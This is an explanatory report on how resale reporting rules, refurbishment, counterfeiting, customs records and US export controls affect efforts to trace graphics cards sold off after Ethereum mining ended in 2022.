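The European Union's tax-reporting directive, known as DAC7, covers many more people. It exempts sellers of goods only if they make fewer than 30 sales in a year and take no more than €2,000, which four or five used RTX 3080s would exceed. Goods include any tangible property, so used cards count. The platform reports each seller's name, address, date of birth and tax number, along with the number of sales and the total paid in each quarter. National tax authorities share the reports with one another, and platforms must keep the underlying records for five to ten years.

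DAC7 does not cover sites that only carry adverts, which include many local classifieds. It began to apply on 1 January 2023, too late for the busy months just after the Merge. Platforms had until the end of 2024 to finish checking the identities of sellers who already had accounts when the rules took effect.

China's E-Commerce Law comes closest to requiring a record of the whole transaction. Platforms must verify sellers' identities and keep information on goods and transactions for at least three years after a sale. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络交易监督管理办法* (2021), which sets detailed rules for online trade, specifies that this information includes payment and delivery records. It also requires platforms to keep video of livestream sales for three years. A delivery record normally contains the recipient's name and address, so these are the only rules of the four that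 effectively cover the buyer. The law also extends platforms' duties to sales by "non-business users", which matters on a site like Xianyu, where people sell their own used goods.

But the three-year minimum ended in June 2025 for a livestream on 21 June 2022, and in December 2025 for a sale on the last day of 2022. Platforms may have kept the data longer, and Chinese authorities can demand whatever still exists. When a user closes an account, however, the platform must delete that user's information unless a law or agreement requires the platform to keep it. The 2021 rules require platforms to keep a seller's identity for three years after the seller leaves, so a platform may still have a miner's name after deleting the list of what he sold.

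China has since tightened its rules, but too late to cover the sales of 2022. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *直播电商监督管理办法* (2025), in force since February 2026, requires platforms to keep a livestream sale's video, viewer interactions, product page, payment and delivery records, again for three years. The State Council of China's *互联网平台企业涉税信息报送规定* (2025) requires platforms to report sellers' identities and income to the tax authorities every quarter. Cheng's *Online platforms file initial tax info* (2025) reports that more than 4,100 platforms had done so by mid-October 2025.

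None of these American, European or Chinese rules requires a platform to record a serial number.

### An example with 200 cards

Suppose an investigator wants to trace 200 RTX 3080s that a miner in Ohio bought from one retailer in early 2021. In October 2022, the miner sold 100 to a dealer in a single lot and the other 100 one by one on eBay.

The retailer's invoice lists the miner's company and a warehouse address. If the retailer scanned every box, the invoice also lists 200 serial numbers. First-sale records are rarely better than this, but this one has shown the wrong owner for every card since October 2022.

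The half sold online brought in about $56,200 at that month's average price. eBay didn't have to file a Form 1099-K, because 100 sales was well below the threshold, and the INFORM Act wasn't yet in force. eBay still has records of the sales, assuming it keeps them as long in the United States as in Europe. With a valid legal request, the investigator could get the names and delivery addresses of the 100 buyers. But if the miner used the same photographs for every listing and gave only the model, eBay's records wouldn't show which card went to which buyer.

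The other half depends on what the dealer logged. If it scanned serial numbers on arrival, the investigator learns which 100 cards it took, and therefore which 100 went to eBay buyers. If it scanned them again when it sold them, the investigator also learns the name of each card's next owner. But if it wrote down only "100 RTX 3080s" and shelved them with identical cards from other miners, the investigator can't tell from its sales records whose old card any customer received.

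To trace a card beyond these buyers, the investigator has to ask each owner in turn who bought it. Someone who bought a card on eBay and sold it to a friend in 2024 could say so if he remembers, and a card that went abroad might have a customs record. If four in five owners could identify the next one, the investigator could follow only about half of the cards through three more sales (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51).

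If the investigator found one of the 200 cards in an office in 2026 and its serial number was legible, they could trace it back to the miner through the board maker, distributor and retailer. The miner would know only that the card went to either the dealer or one of the 100 eBay buyers. A dealer with a good log could check in minutes whether it had ever owned the card. eBay would have no serial number to look up, so the investigator might have to contact all 100 buyers.

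The authorities in Germany or China would have known more about the miner. In Germany in January 2023, at about €550 a card, the fourth eBay sale would have passed DAC7's €2,000 reporting threshold. eBay would then have had to report the miner's name, address and total of 100 sales. On Xianyu, 100 cards at 3,500 yuan each would have brought in 350,000 yuan. Under China's 2021 rules, an individual trader with more than 100,000 yuan in annual sales must register as a business, and the platform must flag unregistered traders in its twice-yearly filings to provincial regulators. Neither report would have included the cards' serial numbers.

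### Private sales and bulk lots

A government that wanted to close these gaps could require the card's serial number to be recorded at every resale. Most of those affected would probably be gamers buying or selling a single card. If the resulting database leaked, burglars could use it to find homes with expensive hardware. The requirement would also be hard to reconcile with ordinary privacy principles, such as eBay's corporate rules, which require its data to be relevant and not excessive for its purpose.

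The INFORM Act requires larger sellers to give buyers a name and address. If a seller works from home, it allows the marketplace to disclose only the country and state. Marketplaces can't use information they collect solely to comply with the Act for any other purpose, unless another law requires it.

A universal rule might lose more information than it gained, because a seller who objects to it can advertise on a classified site and take cash, which may leave no record of the buyer's address either. *INFORM Consumers Act*, a paper from the US policy institute American Action Forum, raised a related worry about small businesses. It welcomed the bill's $20,000 threshold for disclosing sellers' details because the threshold would help keep smaller sellers online.

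Bulk sales raise fewer of these objections. Both parties are usually businesses that already exchange an invoice, and a dealer that tests every card can scan its barcode at the same time. In the example, one dealer's log would cover as many cards as the records of 100 households. Someone building a large stock of cards is also more likely to buy in lots than to win hundreds of separate auctions.

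The easiest way around a bulk rule would be to split the lot. If the rule applied to sales of 50 cards or more, the miner could sell the dealer 49 cards on Monday, 49 on Tuesday and the last two on Wednesday. Lawmakers could prevent this by counting all sales between the same two parties over a year, much as DAC7 counts all of a seller's sales on a platform. That wouldn't catch a buyer who collects cards one at a time from many sellers. eBay could find such a buyer if the orders went to the same name or address, but the US and European rules don't require it to look, because they count sales only by seller.

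## How does refurbishment break the link to the original record?

The investigator in the Ohio example relied on serial numbers and assumed that every card kept its factory number. Refurbishment, which means cleaning, repairing or rebuilding a used card for resale, can make that assumption false. A refurbisher may throw away the box, cover the label, or move the chips to a different circuit board. The parts that stay together determine what an investigator can still learn.

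### What identifies a graphics card?

Shops and warranty departments use the printed serial number. In a customer guide, Nvidia (2023) shows the number on the card's rear plate, near the bracket that holds the card in the computer, with a barcode for scanners. The photographs show data-centre cards, but the guide covers every Nvidia model. The box usually has the same number printed on it, so a shop can scan a card without unpacking it.

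The board can also hold an electronic copy of the serial number in a small permanent memory that Nvidia calls the InfoROM. According to Nvidia's programming reference *Device Queries*, this copy matches the tag on the board. But an investigator can't count on a consumer card to report it. A contributor to *Nvidia gpu serial numbers*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, looked through readings posted online and found that the serial number always seemed to read "N/A" for GeForce cards, Nvidia's gaming range. Some GeForce cards do report one.

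Every Nvidia GPU also has a long identifier called a UUID, which software can read but isn't on any label. Nvidia describes it as permanent but doesn't specify which part of the card stores it. It probably belongs to the GPU and not the board, because in the manual for its monitoring tool, Nvidia warns that several GPUs on one board may share a serial number and recommends the UUID instead.

AMD's equivalent is a unique ID, which *Misc AMDGPU driver information* in the Linux kernel documentation describes as staying the same when the card moves to another computer. The ID seems to come from the GPU itself. In *drm/amdgpu*, an exchange among AMD developers, Nieto (2021) discussed a proposal to derive a standard identifier from the GPU's serial number, which is available from the Vega generation onwards. Nieto thought the driver should return nothing for older cards because a random number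 would be useless.

The driver provides no unique ID for the RX 470, 480, 570, 580 or 590, cheap AMD cards that many miners used, and it reports serial numbers only for certain server cards. The hashrate in September 2022 is consistent with slow, old cards making up most of those mining Ethereum. If they did, the sticker may be the only practical way to identify many of them.

The GPU and the memory chips also have markings, usually a part number and production codes. Chips from one batch normally share these codes, so the markings show what a chip is and roughly when the factory made it, but not which card it came from. The version number of the card's start-up firmware does not identify the card either, because a whole production run can share it and an update changes it.

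This table shows what normally happens to each identifier. The last row's entry for a new board is an inference from the documentation.

| Identifier | Cleaning or minor repair | New memory chips | GPU moved to a new board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial number on the box | Lost if the card gets a new box | Lost if the card gets a new box | Lost |
| Serial number on the card | Stays unless someone removes or covers the label | Stays unless someone removes or covers the label | Stays with the old board |
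| Serial number in the InfoROM | Stays | Stays | Normally stays with the old board |
| Markings on the memory chips | Stay unless someone hides them | Leave with the old chips | Move only if the refurbisher reuses the chips |
| Markings on the GPU | Stay | Stay | Move with the GPU |
| Nvidia's UUID or AMD's unique ID | Stays | Stays | Probably moves with the GPU |

A card's UUID is the identifier most likely to survive a rebuild, but sales records leave it out. The Ohio retailer could scan 200 boxes in a few minutes, but to read 200 UUIDs it would have had to install every card in a computer. A contributor to *get serial number using software for gainward geforce rtx 3060 ghost 12gb*, a discussion on AnandTech's forum, guessed that board makers might have data linking UUIDs to serial numbers. An investigator could use such data to trace a UUID back to the first sale, but without it, a UUID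 helps only if somebody recorded it earlier. Another contributor had read that online games use UUIDs to ban players, so some game companies may have lists of them, but a card in a mining farm wouldn't have been running those games.

### Cleaning and new packaging

The lightest refurbishment is dusting the card, perhaps replacing a fan, testing it and boxing it. An investigator need not lose any information this way. If one of the Ohio cards kept its label, the number on it would still match the retailer's invoice. Even rough cleaning might not matter much. TechSpot mentions cryptocurrency miners in Vietnam who washed cards with a high-powered water jet before selling them, which could ruin a paper sticker but wouldn't change the UUID.

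The link to the original record breaks when a refurbisher sells the card as new, because the deception requires new packaging and usually new labels. The best-documented case is from Binzhou, in China's Shandong province, where police broke up a group doing this in July 2023.

*China's First Public Case of Counterfeit Graphics Cards Exceeding 15 Million CNY* (Xueyang, 2023) gives the fullest account. In February 2023, a man from Jinan, Shandong, bought 90,000 yuan worth of graphics cards from a company in neighbouring Henan. He had expected new stock from 2023, but all the cards bore 2022 dates and showed signs of wiping. Experts found that the trademarks and packaging were counterfeit. Investigators spent two months on the case and made several trips to two cities in Henan, and on 13 July police raided three premises at once.

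Police caught 22 people and placed seven of them in criminal detention. Some members of the group bought used components online, mainly graphics cards, and others cleaned and tested them. Others refurbished the cards and packed them with fake labels, and a sales team sold them. Police seized cards, fans, other parts and a well-known brand's packaging, with convincing imitations of its anti-counterfeiting labels.

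Reports of the case disagree on some details. Tyson, in *Fake 'New' GPU Operation in China Leads to 22 Arrests*, reports 22 arrests, while TechSpot reports only the seven people who faced criminal charges. TechSpot also describes a year-long investigation, but in Xueyang's account the raids came only five months after the purchase in Jinan. Tyson values the seized goods at 15 million yuan, or just over $2 million, but Xueyang uses that figure both for those goods and for the total amount involved since 2022, so the value is uncertain.

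The group handled thousands of cards. At 3,500 yuan each, the price of some RTX 3080s on Xianyu in June 2022, 15 million yuan would buy about 4,300 cards. At 1,000 yuan each, it would buy 15,000, which is less than 0.2% of the cards that stopped mining, using the lower estimate of 8.1 million.

The evidence that these were ex-mining cards is decent but circumstantial. TechSpot reports that police found many mining enclosures in a warehouse, missing their graphics cards. But if the 2022 dates on the Jinan buyer's cards were genuine, those cards had less than nine months to mine Ethereum before the Merge. None of the three accounts traces a card to a particular miner.

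The group's offence was counterfeiting trademarks. As Tyson points out, the business could have been legitimate without the misleading packaging and labels. The labels also mislead anyone tracing the cards. The buyer in Jinan would have had an invoice for new cards, which would have looked like a first-sale record even though each card already had a previous owner. If the serial number on a fake label is invented, a search of the board maker's database returns no record. If it is copied from a genuine card, the search returns the wrong card's record, which is worse because the investigator may believe it. The accounts of the case don't specify which kind of number the group used.

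### Hiding the wear

Miners often ran their cards day and night, and the heat can leave visible traces. In January 2023, the Brazilian YouTuber Iskandar Souza and the repair specialist Paulo Gomes showed how some sellers were hiding these traces. Notebookcheck's *Cryptominers are selling used GPUs as new with repainted VRAM chips* summarises their findings. The memory (VRAM) chips on heavily used cards had yellowed, and someone had painted them black again and added realistic markings. When Gomes peeled the paint off, some of the markings underneath were different. The yellow tint around the edge of the GPU itself remained, apparently because the sellers couldn't remove it.

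The different markings under the paint are strong evidence of deception, since a manufacturer has no reason to paint over one code and print another. Notebookcheck also notes that some chips had the same painted code, but this is weaker evidence because genuine chips from one batch can share codes.

It is less clear who painted the cards and when they had been used for mining. Notebookcheck blames miners, but a refurbisher who bought cards from miners would have had the same motive. Jimenez's *Oh great, crypto miners are selling repainted GPUs and passing them off* identifies the sellers as third-party retailers in China. Jimenez adds that the Brazilian site TecLab had found repainted cards at retailers in Brazil a year earlier, so the practice didn't begin with the Merge. Yellow memory chips don't prove that a card was used for mining, since, according to Jimenez, the yellowing can come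 from long use or from the heat of soldering the chips onto another board. Neither article estimates how many cards were repainted.

Repainting the memory does not change the serial number or the UUID. An investigator with the retailer's invoice could still match a repainted Ohio card, provided the label was genuine. But repainting hides the visible signs of earlier use, and a buyer who thinks a card is new won't ask who had it before or mention a previous owner when reselling it.

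People who repair cards often have to infer their history from their condition. Notebookcheck mentions a German repair service that received 48 defective cards and concluded that they probably came from a badly stored batch of unused mining cards. That may be right, but the conclusion is based on the damage, not paperwork. A better clue on some cards is a counter in the InfoROM that records the total time Nvidia's driver has been running. A card that mined without a break for eighteen months would show about 13,000 hours, far more than most gamers would reach in that time. The total would suggest heavy use but not identify the user, and it would normally stay on the old board if the GPU were moved to a new one.

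Buyers have trouble telling new from used even with much more expensive hardware. In *GPU authenticity*, another thread on Nvidia's forum, a buyer of H100s, data-centre chips costing tens of thousands of dollars, found stickers that didn't seem to belong on factory-sealed cards and wondered whether the cards were counterfeit or refurbished. A reply suggested a cryptographic check that the chip supports when it runs in a suitable server. That check can show that Nvidia made the chip, but not whether the card is new, because a refurbished H100 is also genuine.

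### Moving the chips to a new board

In the most thorough kind of refurbishment, a workshop removes the GPU from its board and solders it to another, sometimes with its old memory. Workshops may do this for honest reasons, such as rescuing a good GPU from a damaged board. Jimenez describes resoldering memory onto a new board as common in repair and refurbishment, and says sellers usually list such cards as "refurbished" or "renewed".

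Some workshops also move GPUs into a different kind of product. TechPowerUp describes a desktop card from a Chinese brand, sold as the "GeForce RTX 3070 TiM". Nvidia doesn't appear to have made a model with that name, and the specifications suggest a laptop GPU. If so, the first-sale record, if the GPU had one, was for a laptop, and someone looking for a missing graphics card would be unlikely to check it. In *Chinese Off-brand VGA Makers Repurpose Mining GPUs as Graphics Cards*, btarunr reports that other small makers have added display outputs and new coolers to mining hardware for gamers. This may leave the old board in place, so some cards under unfamiliar brands may still have their original serial numbers.

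Suppose the dealer in the Ohio example sold one of its RTX 3080s to a workshop, which moved the working GPU, the card's most valuable part, to a new board. The retailer's invoice still lists the original serial number, but that number belongs to the old board, which has no GPU and may have been scrapped. The rebuilt card has a new label or none. An investigator who counted serial numbers would record one card as missing and, if the rebuilt card had a label, another as newly made.

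The workshop might also repair the old board and fit it with a GPU from somewhere else. The card's genuine serial number would then lead back to the Ohio miner, who never owned that GPU. A false label can cause the same kind of mistake, but this one can happen without anyone lying.

The UUID would probably still identify the Ohio GPU, if anyone had recorded it. GPUs may eventually be recognisable without a stored number. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by a fingerprint of their hardware, and their prototype recognised the same GPU up to 100% of the time in small tests. However, a fingerprint is useful only if there is an earlier one to compare it with, and there is no sign that anybody fingerprinted mining cards before the Merge. A new board or different memory might also change the fingerprint.

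### Extra memory for AI

AI models need a lot of memory, so some workshops double the memory on gaming cards. The best-known conversion that could involve ex-mining cards raises the RTX 3080's memory from the standard 10 GB to 20 GB. Tom's Hardware's *Old RTX 3080 GPUs repurposed and modded for Chinese market* reported large quantities of these cards in China, labelled as AI cards and fitted with coolers suited to tightly packed servers.

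Much of the evidence for these cards comes from sellers. Aylesbury's *Old NVIDIA GPU's Being Repurposed Into AI Accelerators in China* describes a Xianyu listing with a screenshot from GPU-Z, a program that displays a card's specifications. The screenshot supports the seller's claim about the memory, but the seller provided it, and it doesn't show how many such cards were in stock or where they came from.

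A later example, sold under the brand Fengpo, is better documented because an independent reviewer examined it. HotHardware's *Frankenstein GeForce RTX 3080 Spotted With 20GB VRAM And 4090 Cooler* describes how a blogger on the Chinese video site Bilibili removed the cooler and ran tests. 80 Level's *Custom NVIDIA RTX 3080 From China Packs 20 GB of Memory* adds that the card had 20 memory chips spread over both sides of the board, a cooler from another company's RTX 4090, and a configuration that Nvidia never officially sold. The card came in its own retail box, so a shop's record of the sale would look like the first sale of a new Fengpo product.

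Doubling a card's memory doesn't always require a new board. According to Club386's *Chinese brand Fengpo launches RTX 3080 20GB card*, Fengpo used empty memory positions already on the board. If that was the original board, its electronic serial number may have survived the rebranding even if its label didn't. TweakTown reports converted RTX 3080s in many makes and models, which would make sense if some workshops kept the original boards and coolers.

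A standard RTX 3080 has ten memory chips, so a card with 20 needs ten more. If a workshop took those from another RTX 3080, it would have turned two cards into one working card and a GPU without memory. The reports on the Fengpo card don't establish whether its chips were new or salvaged.

Many of the converted RTX 3080s probably began as mining cards. The model was on sale for two years before the Merge, and miners used it heavily. A workshop also needs a supply of cheap, similar cards, which a mining farm has when it closes. But this evidence is circumstantial. Thubron's *Nvidia RTX 3080 ex-cryptomining cards are being turned into 20GB AI accelerators* presents the cards as former mining hardware in its title, but the article describes them only as "likely" to have been used for mining.

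TweakTown's *Ex-crypto mining GPUs repurposed into AI cards* gives a slightly different history, in which 20 GB versions were already selling in China for about $600 a year earlier, for mining, and AI demand then pushed the price above $900. It's odd that miners would have paid for the extra memory, since Ethereum's data set took up only a few gigabytes. Some of those cards may have left the factory with 20 GB. Nvidia had planned a 20 GB version of the RTX 3080 Ti, a faster model, but cancelled it shortly before the announcement. *Cancelled Gigabyte RTX 3080 Ti 20GB Achieves 98 MH/s in Ethereum Mining* reports that limited quantities of finished cards reached buyers anyway. The one in the test mined at 98 MH/s, barely faster than an ordinary RTX 3080 with half the memory.

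Recently converted cards are also less likely to have come from miners. HostZealot's *Modified Versions of GeForce RTX 3080 with 20 GB Are Back* (2026) gives a price of about $445 in August 2026. By then the RTX 3080 was six years old and many gamers had replaced theirs, so workshops no longer depended on miners for supply.

Two other models could have mined Ethereum. TweakTown mentions a 16 GB RX 580, with twice the usual maximum memory, as another mining card converted for AI. TechPowerUp describes an eBay seller who offered upgraded RTX 2080 Tis for $499, when unmodified ones cost $300 to $400, and thought the cards might have been used for mining. Neither report traces a card to a miner.

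Nvidia first sold the RTX 4090 in October 2022, about four weeks after the Merge, so no RTX 4090 could have lost its income from Ethereum that September. The RTX 4080 followed in November 2022 and the RTX 5080 in January 2025. Workshops in China have doubled the RTX 4090's memory from 24 GB to 48 GB, and US limits on exporting the card there made existing ones more valuable. *Modified NVIDIA RTX 4080 GPUs with 32GB VRAM Appear in China*, an anonymous summary, describes RTX 4080s with double the usual 16 GB, which needed modified drivers and were listed on Xianyu for more than 10,000 yuan. Sellers have since offered RTX 5080s with extra memory.

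An owner could have mined another coin with any of these newer cards, usually at a loss. Rebuilding them breaks the link to their first sale, as it does for an RTX 3080. But converted RTX 4090s aren't evidence of where Ethereum's old cards went, so any estimate of ex-mining cards that counts converted cards for sale should exclude these newer models.

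## What happens to the trail when used cards cross borders?

When a used card leaves a country, its earlier records, such as the Ohio dealer's log, stay behind. Customs paperwork might have continued the trail, but it describes whole shipments rather than individual cards.

Some cross-border sales are ordinary exports, in which the seller declares the cards honestly, pays any tax and has any required licence. A parallel import is a genuine product that a trader brings into a country outside the maker's authorised distribution. It can be lawful, and a lawful export from one country is often a parallel import in the country that receives it. Smuggling means hiding goods from customs, lying about what they are, or exporting them without a required licence. People in the trade use "grey channel" loosely for any route outside authorised distribution, lawful or not.

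Whether a parallel import is legal depends on the country. In the European Union, a trademark owner can generally object when a dealer imports genuine goods that the owner first sold outside the European Economic Area. A German dealer who buys used RTX 3080s in China to resell at home might therefore infringe a trademark, while a gamer who orders one for himself normally wouldn't. American law is more permissive towards genuine goods. Russia legalised parallel imports of many foreign brands in 2022, after their makers stopped supplying it, so a shipment can enter Russia legally even if exporting it broke American law.

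### Why the cards travel

Traders move used cards because prices differ between countries. In June 2022, the cheapest Xianyu adverts that TechRadar reported offered RTX 3080s at $523, while the eBay average was $728. Buying 100 cards at the first price and selling them at the second would have made $20,500 before freight, tax, fees and returns. But some of those adverts were bait, and the sellers' real prices would have removed most or all of the profit. The eBay price also fell by $63 over the next two months, so cards in a slow shipment lost value on the way.

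Price gaps between countries can arise when mining farms close in one region, leaving a local surplus, while gamers elsewhere still want cards. Exchange rates and makers' different prices in different countries can also create gaps. An honest trader can profit from any of these gaps.

Taxes also create price gaps, but mostly smugglers profit from them. The United States, the EU and China belong to the Information Technology Agreement, a trade treaty covering most computer equipment, so they charge no ordinary customs duty on graphics cards. Brazil has not joined, and its simplified system for parcels has charged 60% on goods of this value, before state tax. An RTX 3060 Ti bought in China for $325 would therefore cost at least $520. The tax keeps Brazilian prices high, but importers who pay it don't profit from the difference.

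### What customs records show

Customs officers sort goods by tariff code, and most countries use the same first six digits. Graphics cards usually fall under one of two codes. The United States has treated them as parts and accessories of computers (8473.30), while other countries often use a code for other computer units (8471.80). Code 8473.30 also covers motherboards and memory modules.

Neither code separates used cards from new ones, an RTX 3080 from an RTX 3060, or a gaming card from a data-centre card. Customs authorities could give used cards a separate code, as they do for worn clothing and used tyres. Broken electronics going for scrap have had their own heading (8549) since 2022, but working ex-mining cards are still classified with new ones.

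Published trade statistics normally give the monthly value of goods under each code and the countries involved. Ten thousand used RTX 3080s, at the average eBay price in October 2022, would add $5.6 million to a category worth billions of dollars a year, so a researcher would be unlikely to notice them. Comparing one country's exports with another's imports doesn't help much, because the exporter may have used one code and the importer the other.

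Individual customs declarations include the trader's name, a description, a weight and a value. Authorities generally keep them confidential, although some countries release shipping records. The United States publishes many manifests for goods arriving by sea but not by air, and graphics cards are light and valuable enough to ship by air. The declared "country of origin" can also mislead, because it means the country where the card was made. If a card made in China is used for mining in Ohio for two years and then sold to a buyer in Brazil, its country of origin is still China.

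Cards can cross some borders without a customs declaration. A dealer in Poland doesn't need one to send a pallet of cards to Spain, because both countries are in the EU's customs union. Russia and Kazakhstan belong to another customs union, so goods moving between them don't go through ordinary customs clearance either.

Small parcels leave less information than bulk shipments. American exporters generally have to file an electronic declaration when goods under one code are worth more than $2,500. If the Ohio dealer exported 50 of its RTX 3080s in October 2022, the shipment would have been worth about $28,100, so the government would have a record of the foreign recipient. An eBay seller who mailed one $562 card would usually have filled in only a short postal form with a description, weight and value. A parcel would have needed at least five cards at that price to exceed the threshold. Stricter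 rules apply to some destinations and to goods that need a licence.

Importing countries have their own exemptions. The United States admitted most parcels worth up to $800 without duty and with little paperwork until it suspended the exemption in 2025. The average eBay price of a used RTX 3080 stayed within that limit after May 2022. The suspension doesn't add any detail to the entries for parcels that arrived in 2022.

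None of these forms normally includes a card's serial number. Some traders attach a packing list that does, usually because the buyer wants to check the delivery.

### When is a used card electronic waste?

The Basel Convention, a treaty on international shipments of waste, could produce better records for some cards. Since 1 January 2025, its consent procedure has covered all electronic waste, hazardous or not. An exporter must notify the authorities, and the importing country must agree before the shipment leaves. The United States has signed but not ratified the treaty, and members ordinarily can't trade such waste with non-members without a separate agreement.

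A working card that someone will use again isn't normally waste, so the procedure doesn't cover it, but a broken card on its way to a scrapyard counts as waste. Cards going abroad for repair are harder to classify because countries disagree about when repairable equipment becomes waste. A mixed crate from a closed mining farm might contain all three kinds.

Where EU rules on used electronics apply, an exporter who claims that used equipment works must provide an invoice, evidence that each item was tested, and protective packaging. The test record should name the item and give its identification number if it has one, but that can be a type number shared by every card of the same model. A careful exporter might also record serial numbers, which would make the test record more useful for tracing cards than the customs form.

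The 2025 rules came more than two years after the Merge and don't apply retrospectively, so they add nothing to the trail of a card that crossed a border in late 2022.

### Do US export controls cover mining cards?

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most US export controls. Its *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country) of U.S.-origin items* explains that a US-origin product stays under the rules however many times its owners resell it. The rules apply to shipments between two foreign countries and to transfers within one, so a sale between two people in Singapore can require a US licence.

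Many graphics cards aren't of US origin, because factories in Asia make the chips and assemble the boards. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* lists other ways the rules can apply. They cover everything physically in the United States, which included the Ohio cards before they left. They also cover some foreign-made goods that contain enough controlled American parts or are the product of certain American technology. A product can fall under the rules without needing a licence. Whether a graphics card needs one depends mainly on its computing performance, destination and recipient.

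No performance limit existed on the day of the Merge. BIS introduced the first one in October 2022. It applied only to chips that scored at least 4,800 for computing performance and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). Gaming cards had no connection that fast, so it did not cover them. A year later, BIS replaced those conditions with simpler performance categories (Federal Register, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023), which brought in the fastest gaming cards.

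The score, called total processing performance, measures how much arithmetic a chip can do per second, with more credit for more precise numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

Score = 2 × multiply-and-add operations per second (in trillions) × number of bits

The score includes a factor of 2 because multiplying and adding count as two operations. Nvidia lists the RTX 3090 at 142 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a figure that already counts them separately. The card therefore performs 71 trillion multiply-and-add operations per second, and its score is 2 × 71 × 16 = 2,272, less than half the limit of 4,800.

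Besides the 4,800 limit on the score, BIS limits performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip scoring 1,600 or more can need a licence for China and some other destinations if its density is at least 3.2. The RTX 3090's chip measures about 628 square millimetres, so its density is 3.6. An exemption for consumer products keeps the card off the controlled list. It covers chips that score below 4,800 and whose makers neither designed nor marketed them for data centres.

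This table applies the test to several gaming cards. The scores for the RTX 4090 and 4090D come from the Tom's Hardware article *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon'*, and the others follow from Nvidia's published specifications.

| Card | Score | Density | On the controlled list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 Ti | about 1,040 | 2.6 | No, below every limit |
| RTX 3080 (10 GB) | about 1,900 | 3.0 | No, below every limit |
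| RTX 3090 | about 2,270 | 3.6 | No, because of the consumer exemption |
| RTX 3090 Ti | about 2,560 | 4.1 | No, because of the consumer exemption |
| RTX 4090D | 4,707 | 7.7 | No, because of the consumer exemption |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 8.7 | Yes |

The RTX 4090 is the only card here above 4,800, and it went on sale after the Merge. Nvidia made the slightly slower 4090D for China to stay below the limit. The RTX 3090 Ti was Nvidia's fastest gaming card when Ethereum mining ended, so no Nvidia gaming card that was mining Ethereum at the Merge is on the controlled list.

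Tom's Hardware described Chinese sellers turning RTX 3080s, 3090s and 4090s into AI cards as a way to partly work around US sanctions. This doesn't mean that the 3080 and 3090 were themselves banned, since buyers may have wanted them in place of banned data-centre chips.

The formula is also easy to get wrong. PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China* tells readers to double a GPU's highest throughput and multiply by the number of bits, but the published throughput normally includes the doubling already. Nvidia also advertises a second figure, twice as high, for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the official score excludes this shortcut. Applying PC Gamer's formula to the higher figure would give an RTX 3090 a score of 9,088, wrongly putting it far over the limit.

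The treatment of rebuilt cards is less settled. Extra memory doesn't change the score, so a 20 GB RTX 3080 is still below every limit. But an RTX 3090 depends on the consumer exemption. If a workshop fitted one with a server cooler and sold it as a data-centre card, a regulator might argue that the exemption no longer applied. The exemption's text doesn't specify whether a later reseller's marketing counts.

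An uncontrolled model can still need a licence because of where it is going or who will receive it. In 2023, the United States extended its sanctions on Russia to all goods in several tariff chapters, including the two that cover computers and electronics. A used RTX 3080 sent from Ohio to Russia would need a licence despite its low score. BIS also keeps an Entity List of organisations that generally can't receive anything subject to its rules without a licence, even if the goods are ordinary. A reseller who doesn't know the final buyer can't be sure that a sale is lawful, even if the card is well below the performance limit.

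### How the rules changed in 2026

The rules changed twice in 2026, but mostly for chips much newer than the mining cards. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case review for some advanced chips going from the United States to China, including Nvidia's H200. Applicants must provide sales figures and arrange independent testing, among other conditions. BIS still presumes that it will refuse a license for shipments to China from a third country or transfers within China.

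An RTX 4090 is within the January rule's performance limits, so a company exporting one to China from the United States could get a case-by-case review. Someone sending the same card to China from Malaysia would face a presumption of refusal. A licence exception for consumer cards may remove the need to apply in either case. Where it doesn't, used cards are at a disadvantage because many are already abroad and a small dealer would struggle to provide the required evidence.

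In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the Bureau saw a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. The rule also formally cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for the most powerful chips almost everywhere but never came into force in practice.

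The November rule also restricts foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The threshold is a combined score of 12 million, equivalent to about 2,270 RTX 4090s. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the restriction can bind the current holder of the chips even if that holder had no part in the original sale. The firm lists no new performance limits for individual chips, so mining-era gaming cards are still outside these controls.

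A holder can usually work out a card's status from its model name, so the controls can be enforced without a history of previous owners and don't create one. An honest seller needs to know the model, the destination and the recipient, but not the serial number.

### Where have ex-mining cards gone?

The best-documented route for ex-mining cards runs from China to Brazil, but the evidence covers only a handful of cards. Iskandar Souza and Paulo Gomes examined the repainted RTX 3060 Tis, which were imported from China, and HotHardware reports that they bought one from a shop on AliExpress, a Chinese marketplace that sells mainly to foreign customers. According to Club386's *GPU market takes turn for worse as unscrupulous sellers disguise mining-damaged cards*, the cards came in sealed boxes with apparently intact warranty stickers.

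Club386 took the packaging as a sign that the operation wasn't small, but it had no estimate of how many cards were in circulation. Gomes cautioned that these were his personal conclusions and might be wrong. The purchase is good evidence that such cards could reach Brazil from China through an ordinary online shop, but it doesn't establish how many did.

Other reports about AliExpress are vaguer. TechPowerUp wrote that refurbished mining cards frequently appeared there but gave no count. Tom's Hardware found the rebuilt 20 GB RTX 3080s on AliExpress at about $917 each, but also reported that sellers offered them only in China's domestic market. These two claims are hard to reconcile if AliExpress was selling the cards to its usual foreign customers. Listings are also weak evidence of trade, because a seller can advertise the same stock several times and may never sell it.

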